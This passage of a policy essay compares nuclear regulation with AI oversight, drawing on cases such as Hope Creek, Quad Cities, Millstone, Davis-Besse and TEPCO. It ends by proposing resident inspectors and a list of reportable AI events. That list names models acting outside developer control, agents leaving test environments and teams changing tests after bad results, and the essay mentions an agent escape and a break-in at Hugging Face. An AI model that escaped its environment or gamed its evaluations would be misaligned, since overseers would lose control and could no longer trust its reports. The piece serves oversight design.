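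NRC resident inspectors work full-time at each plant. They read the logs and the corrective-action reports, attend daily meetings, and walk around the plant to compare the paperwork with the equipment. Companies are not allowed to warn staff that an inspector is coming. The NRC normally moves its inspectors after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

### Forty days of water in the oil

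Hope Creek, a plant in New Jersey that the company PSEG runs, has four emergency diesel generators that supply the electricity to keep the reactor cool if the plant loses outside power. In early 2025, water began leaking into the lubricating oil of generator D. The dates below come from the NRC's *Hope Creek Generating Station* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
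| 23 January | In a routine test, pressure across the oil filter was 13 pounds per square inch; the limit was 10 and the usual reading about zero | Marked the test satisfactory and sent an oil sample to a laboratory |
| 26 January | After an alarm, about half a litre of water in a connected oil tank | Filed a corrective-action report, judged the generator fit for use and decided against another sample of the main oil |
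| 27 January | More water in the tank | Had just taken generator A out of service for planned maintenance; engineers asked for a sample of the main oil, but nobody took one |
| 31 January | A filter alarm, then the laboratory result: 36 times the permitted amount of water | Declared D out of service and began reducing the reactor's power |
| 9 February | Two possible causes still open after repairs | Returned D to service |
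| 19 February | Milky oil after another test | Kept D out of service |
| 26–27 February | A displaced seal in the oil cooler was letting water in | Replaced the seal and returned D to service on 4 March |

With A and D both out of service on 31 January, PSEG's licence gave it two hours to restore one of them and another 12 hours to shut the reactor down. At 21:10 the NRC agreed to allow more time, and A was working again 11 minutes later. The start of a required shutdown must be reported within four hours, so PSEG would have had to tell the NRC that night even with no inspectors at the plant.

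The test record of 23 January already contained the evidence. Someone wrote down a reading of 13 and marked the test "satisfactory", although the instructions called for a report on anything above 10. Software that compared the two numbers could have blocked that entry. An AI developer's release tool could likewise block a "satisfactory" entry for a score above the company's threshold.

The NRC's inspectors didn't catch the reading at the time either. They classed the violation as "self-revealed", meaning the fault became obvious before anyone found it by inspection. But the plant's records let them identify three missed opportunities in the first five days. They also concluded that the water would probably have stopped generator D from working as needed in an emergency.

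On 4 September the NRC issued a violation of low-to-moderate safety significance, according to the NRC's *2025 Reactor Actions*. NucNet, a nuclear news service, reports that Hope Creek was one of five reactors in the second of the NRC's five performance categories for 2025. Reactors in the lowest category have to shut down.

The repair soon mattered, when Hope Creek lost all outside power at 02:09 on 23 February 2026. According to the plant's account of the outage in NRC's *Event Notification Report for February 24, 2026* (2026), all the emergency generators started as expected.

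### The spill that nobody logged

At Quad Cities, a plant in Illinois, staff kept an event out of the records altogether. During a refuelling shutdown in March 2023, workers had to confirm that 177 drain valves were closed before testing the control rods. An operator told them to skip the checklist, but someone still marked the check as complete. The valves were open, and at least 1,200 gallons of cooling water drained from the reactor vessel in about six minutes, spraying at least two workers in the face.

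Nobody recorded the water drainage in the operating log or mentioned it at the daily meetings that inspectors attended, according to NRC's *Quad Cities Nuclear Power Station* (2025). A supervisor who knew about the valves blamed broken hoses and filed a false corrective-action report. The supervisor later told investigators that the reason for not telling the truth was fear of a senior manager's anger. Even after correcting the report, the company estimated that the water would have taken one to eight hours to drain down to the fuel, but it would have taken about 15 minutes.

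Inspectors learned of the event after eight days by following up information they had picked up at the plant. Inspectors who could talk to staff and look at the valves were a much better check than a tamper-evident log, which would have preserved the story about the hoses.

The NRC's response was slow and fairly mild. It opened an investigation in August 2023, concluded it in September 2024 and completed the follow-up inspections only in April 2025. In July 2025 the company agreed to improve its training, corrective-action programme and safety culture. In return, the NRC dropped six apparent violations and imposed no fine, although it issued violations to two former operators. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the NRC, called the affair a "shocking coverup" in *Coverup of 2023 Quad Cities Accident Confirms Independent Nuclear Power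 Oversight Needed* (2025).

### How the law protects nuclear workers

Congress first protected nuclear whistleblowers in 1978, in what is now section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act. The section covers workers who report a suspected violation of nuclear safety law to their employer or the NRC, and workers who refuse to break that law after explaining why. The worker has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor and can go to federal court if the department takes more than a year to decide. The contributing-factor test applies.

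Section 211 requires a violation, but this is a smaller obstacle for nuclear workers than for AI employees in California. Under Criterion 16, a plant must correct any condition that threatens the quality of its safety equipment, so most dangers a worker might notice are also possible violations.

Section 211 also bars the NRC from delaying action on a serious hazard because a retaliation case is pending. If the Department of Labor finds no retaliation, the NRC may not treat that as evidence that the hazard isn't real. Regulators in other industries would benefit from separating the question of retaliation from the question of safety as clearly.

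The NRC's rule, 10 CFR 50.7, makes retaliation a regulatory violation. The agency can fine the company or suspend its licence, but it can't order the company to rehire a worker. The Department of Labor handles that. The rule also forbids agreements that would discourage workers from going to the NRC.

In 1996 the NRC added a nonbinding policy statement on what it calls a safety-conscious work environment, in which staff can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. If the NRC finds that this fear has spread through a group of workers, it usually asks the company, in a public "chilling effect letter," how it will address the problem.

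### What happens to an allegation

A worker can take a concern to an NRC resident inspector, regional office or telephone hotline. NRC staff then decide whether to inspect the plant, open an investigation or ask the company for a response without naming the worker, and they write to the worker with the result. If the worker alleges retaliation, the NRC usually can't investigate without revealing who complained.

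The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* counts 261 allegations in 2024, down from 268 in 2023. One allegation can contain several concerns. Over five years the NRC substantiated about 22 per cent of concerns about reactors and 47 per cent of concerns about other users of nuclear material, such as fuel factories and hospitals. In 2024 the figures were 18 and 39 per cent, though some concerns were still open.

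These rates show that the programme produces real findings. The other 82 per cent of reactor concerns were not necessarily false, because the NRC may have found too little evidence. Companies also use the programme, and submitted 48 per cent of the concerns about deliberate or reckless violations in 2024.

The NRC has much less success with retaliation complaints. By the end of April 2025, it had not substantiated any of those it received in 2024. Most of the complaints that warranted investigation were still open, so some may yet be substantiated. But workers had withdrawn 83 per cent of the plausible complaints that were closed. Some may have settled their disputes or lost interest, and others may have decided it wasn't worth continuing.

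The NRC opened 23 retaliation investigations in fiscal year 2025, more than double the 10 it opened in 2022, according to its *Office of Investigations Annual Report*. Morgan Lewis notes in *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026) that the number is still well below its pre-pandemic level.

The NRC also uses the allegations to look for workforces that are afraid to raise concerns. It compares the number of allegations from on-site sources at each plant with the median for operating plants, which was three in 2024. A plant with two reactors gets a closer review if it has more than three times the median, or more than nine that year. St. Lucie in Florida had 20 and Quad Cities had 11. The NRC does not publish figures by site for small licensees, because an employer could too easily guess who had complained.

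### Millstone: outside oversight of how managers treat staff

Northeast Utilities ran three reactors at Millstone, in Connecticut. In 1992 an engineer, George Galatis, noticed that crews at Unit 1 were moving all the reactor's fuel into a storage pool during refuelling, sooner after shutdown than the plant's safety analysis allowed. He spent years trying to get the company and the NRC to act. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency's staff had known about the practice and tolerated it.

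Another engineer there, Paul Blanch, had trouble before Galatis did, and in 1993 the NRC fined the company $100,000 for retaliating against Blanch. The fine evidently changed little, because an NRC review in 1996 described a work environment that had not tolerated dissenting views for several years.

By the spring of 1996 all three reactors had stopped, and the NRC decided that none could restart without a vote of its commissioners. In October it ordered Northeast to produce a plan for handling employees' concerns and to pay an independent organisation to oversee that plan. The NRC approved Little Harbor Consultants for the job. The consultants interviewed staff, watched how managers dealt with complaints and reported to the NRC as well as the company.

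Unit 3 restarted in 1998 and Unit 2 in 1999, the same year the NRC ended the oversight order. Unit 1 never ran again. In 1997 the NRC had also proposed a $2.1 million fine, its largest up to then. In 1999 the company pleaded guilty to federal crimes, including false statements to the NRC about operators' training, and agreed to pay $10 million.

The shutdown almost certainly cost much more than the fines. Unit 3, which could produce about 1,150 megawatts, was idle for more than two years. At an assumed price of $30 per megawatt-hour, its electricity was worth about $830,000 a day, so two and a half idle days cost as much as the NRC's record fine.

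Nobody can say how much of the later improvement was due to Little Harbor, because Northeast also replaced senior managers and badly needed permission to restart its reactors. But the arrangement gave the regulator a continuing account of how managers treated people who complained, which a fine would not have done. A regulator could impose the same remedy on an AI developer that had retaliated against its safety staff.

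### Davis-Besse: inaccurate answers to the regulator

In August 2001 the NRC asked the operators of many reactors about cracks in the tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's steel lid. Such cracks leak cooling water containing boric acid, which can corrode steel. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, gave the NRC a reassuring account of its earlier inspections, but did not make clear that hardened acid deposits had stopped inspectors from seeing much of the lid.

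NRC staff drafted an order for the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but then accepted a date in February 2002. In March, workers found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the reactor's high-pressure water.

Earlier records had also been wrong. In 2000 an engineer recorded that cleaning of the lid was complete when large deposits remained. Yet the company had video of the deposits, and the NRC's inspector general found that an inspector at the plant had received a report about them that year but no one followed up. The inspector general also found that the NRC had let the plant run until February partly to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an earlier shutdown.

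Davis-Besse stayed closed until March 2004. The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005, and in 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Juries later convicted two former employees of concealing facts from the NRC, and both received probation. The NRC ordered regular inspections of vessel lids at similar plants and added safety culture to its routine oversight.

The NRC could punish the inaccurate answers under Section 50.9, but the rule did not prevent them. NRC staff would have learned more from the full videos than from the company's letters. Similarly, a regulator that wants to know how dangerous a model is should ask for a sample of the model's raw answers as well as the developer's summary.

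### Tokyo Electric: the regulator that named its source

In 1989 Kei Sugaoka, who worked for General Electric, found cracks in a piece of equipment he was inspecting at Tokyo Electric's Fukushima Daiichi plant. He said he was told to edit the cracks out of a video. In 2000, after leaving General Electric, he wrote to the Japanese ministry that regulated nuclear power.

Officials gave Tokyo Electric information that identified Sugaoka, then relied heavily on the company to investigate the accusations against it, and two years passed. Sugaoka no longer had a job in the industry to lose, but a contractor who still worked at the plant would have learned that the regulator might reveal a whistleblower's identity to the company.

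In August 2002, after General Electric had cooperated with the inquiry, the regulator announced 29 suspected cases of falsified inspection and repair records at 13 reactors. Tokyo Electric's chairman and president resigned. The government ordered one Fukushima reactor to close for a year because staff had cheated on a leak test of its containment. By April 2003 the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for inspection.

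Japan then made operators' own inspections a legal duty and raised the penalties for falsifying them. It also set official standards for how much wear was acceptable in used equipment. Before that, engineers who found a small crack expected to have to restore the part to its original condition, even if they thought the crack was harmless, which gave them a reason not to report it. AI developers' thresholds could have the same effect. If a score of 21 automatically cancels a launch but a score of 20 has no consequences, testers will be under pressure to find a reason to discard a 21.

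The scandal did not reveal that an accidental chain reaction had continued for about seven hours at Fukushima Daiichi in 1978. Tokyo Electric disclosed it only in 2007.

### Why are some workers still afraid?

Some nuclear workers are still afraid to raise concerns, despite the NRC's powers. At St. Lucie, allegations from people on site rose from four in 2023 to 20 in 2024. The NRC interviewed about 75 people in the operations department, which runs the reactors, and concluded that senior managers' behaviour had made most operators unwilling to raise nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. Staff in other departments felt free to speak to managers, but most of the 12 interviewed were hesitant to use the company's employee concerns programme.

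In Straight Arrow News' *Florida nuclear plant workers feared retaliation over safety concerns*, the NRC's spokesman said that the company had identified the problem first and that it was not plant-wide. This is only mildly reassuring, because operators are the people most likely to notice something wrong with a running reactor.

Inspectors found no new problems when they returned in March 2025. According to later NRC figures, allegations from outside the agency fell from 21 in 2024 to three in 2025 and two in the first half of 2026. The fall may mean that staff now trust their managers or that they have given up on the NRC, and only interviews can distinguish the two explanations.

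The NRC issued no chilling effect letters in 2024. According to The Tributary, St. Lucie's owner said that it received no formal violation for the chilled environment because it was already correcting the problem. The Tributary also quotes Lyman's view that inspectors are discouraged from escalating their findings. St. Lucie kept the best safety rating throughout, so the rating alone would not have shown an outsider that most operators were afraid to speak up.

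The NRC has power over companies, but it can't easily change how managers behave day to day. The supervisor at Quad Cities feared one manager's anger, which may never have met the legal definition of retaliation. Still, the system let frightened workers take concerns to someone other than their managers, and the many allegations from St. Lucie reached people who could enter the plant and interview the workers' colleagues.

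### What AI oversight lacks

No American AI developer needs a licence to train or release a model. The NRC could keep Millstone's reactors closed until the company changed how it treated staff, whereas California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation of SB 53. The European Commission can go further and order a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model from the EU market, but the company doesn't need the Commission's approval to release the model.

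A licence for frontier models would favour large companies that can afford the paperwork, and the regulator would struggle to write the conditions. PSEG's staff could compare a reading of 13 with a limit of 10 because engineers have decades of experience with diesel generators, but nobody has comparable experience of how a novice-help score relates to the chance of an attack.

Resident inspectors would be easier to introduce. A regulator would need only 12 to place two at each of six large developers, plus specialists to support them. METR's staff at Anthropic do something similar, but by invitation. An inspector with a legal right of entry could also hear about the April run directly from the tester, and the company need not know they had spoken.

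AI also has no agreed list of reportable events comparable to the NRC's. SB 53 mostly waits for death or injury, while the eight-hour rule for reactors covers a fault that could have disabled a safety system, even if nobody needed the system that day. An AI list based on the same principle might look like this:

| Deadline | Possible reportable event |
|---|---|
| One hour | A model is acting outside the developer's control, or someone is stealing its weights |
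| Eight hours | An agent has left its test environment, or monitoring of a dangerous model has failed |
| 60 days, in writing | A model scored above a danger threshold, a team changed a test after a bad result, or the company released an untested checkpoint |

Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to report the escape of 26 May within eight hours of discovering it, probably weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company in the invented case would have had until mid-June to report the April score of 24, after the launch on 3 June. The deadline for reporting a result above a threshold should therefore be much shorter than 60 days, or the company should have to report it before any release.
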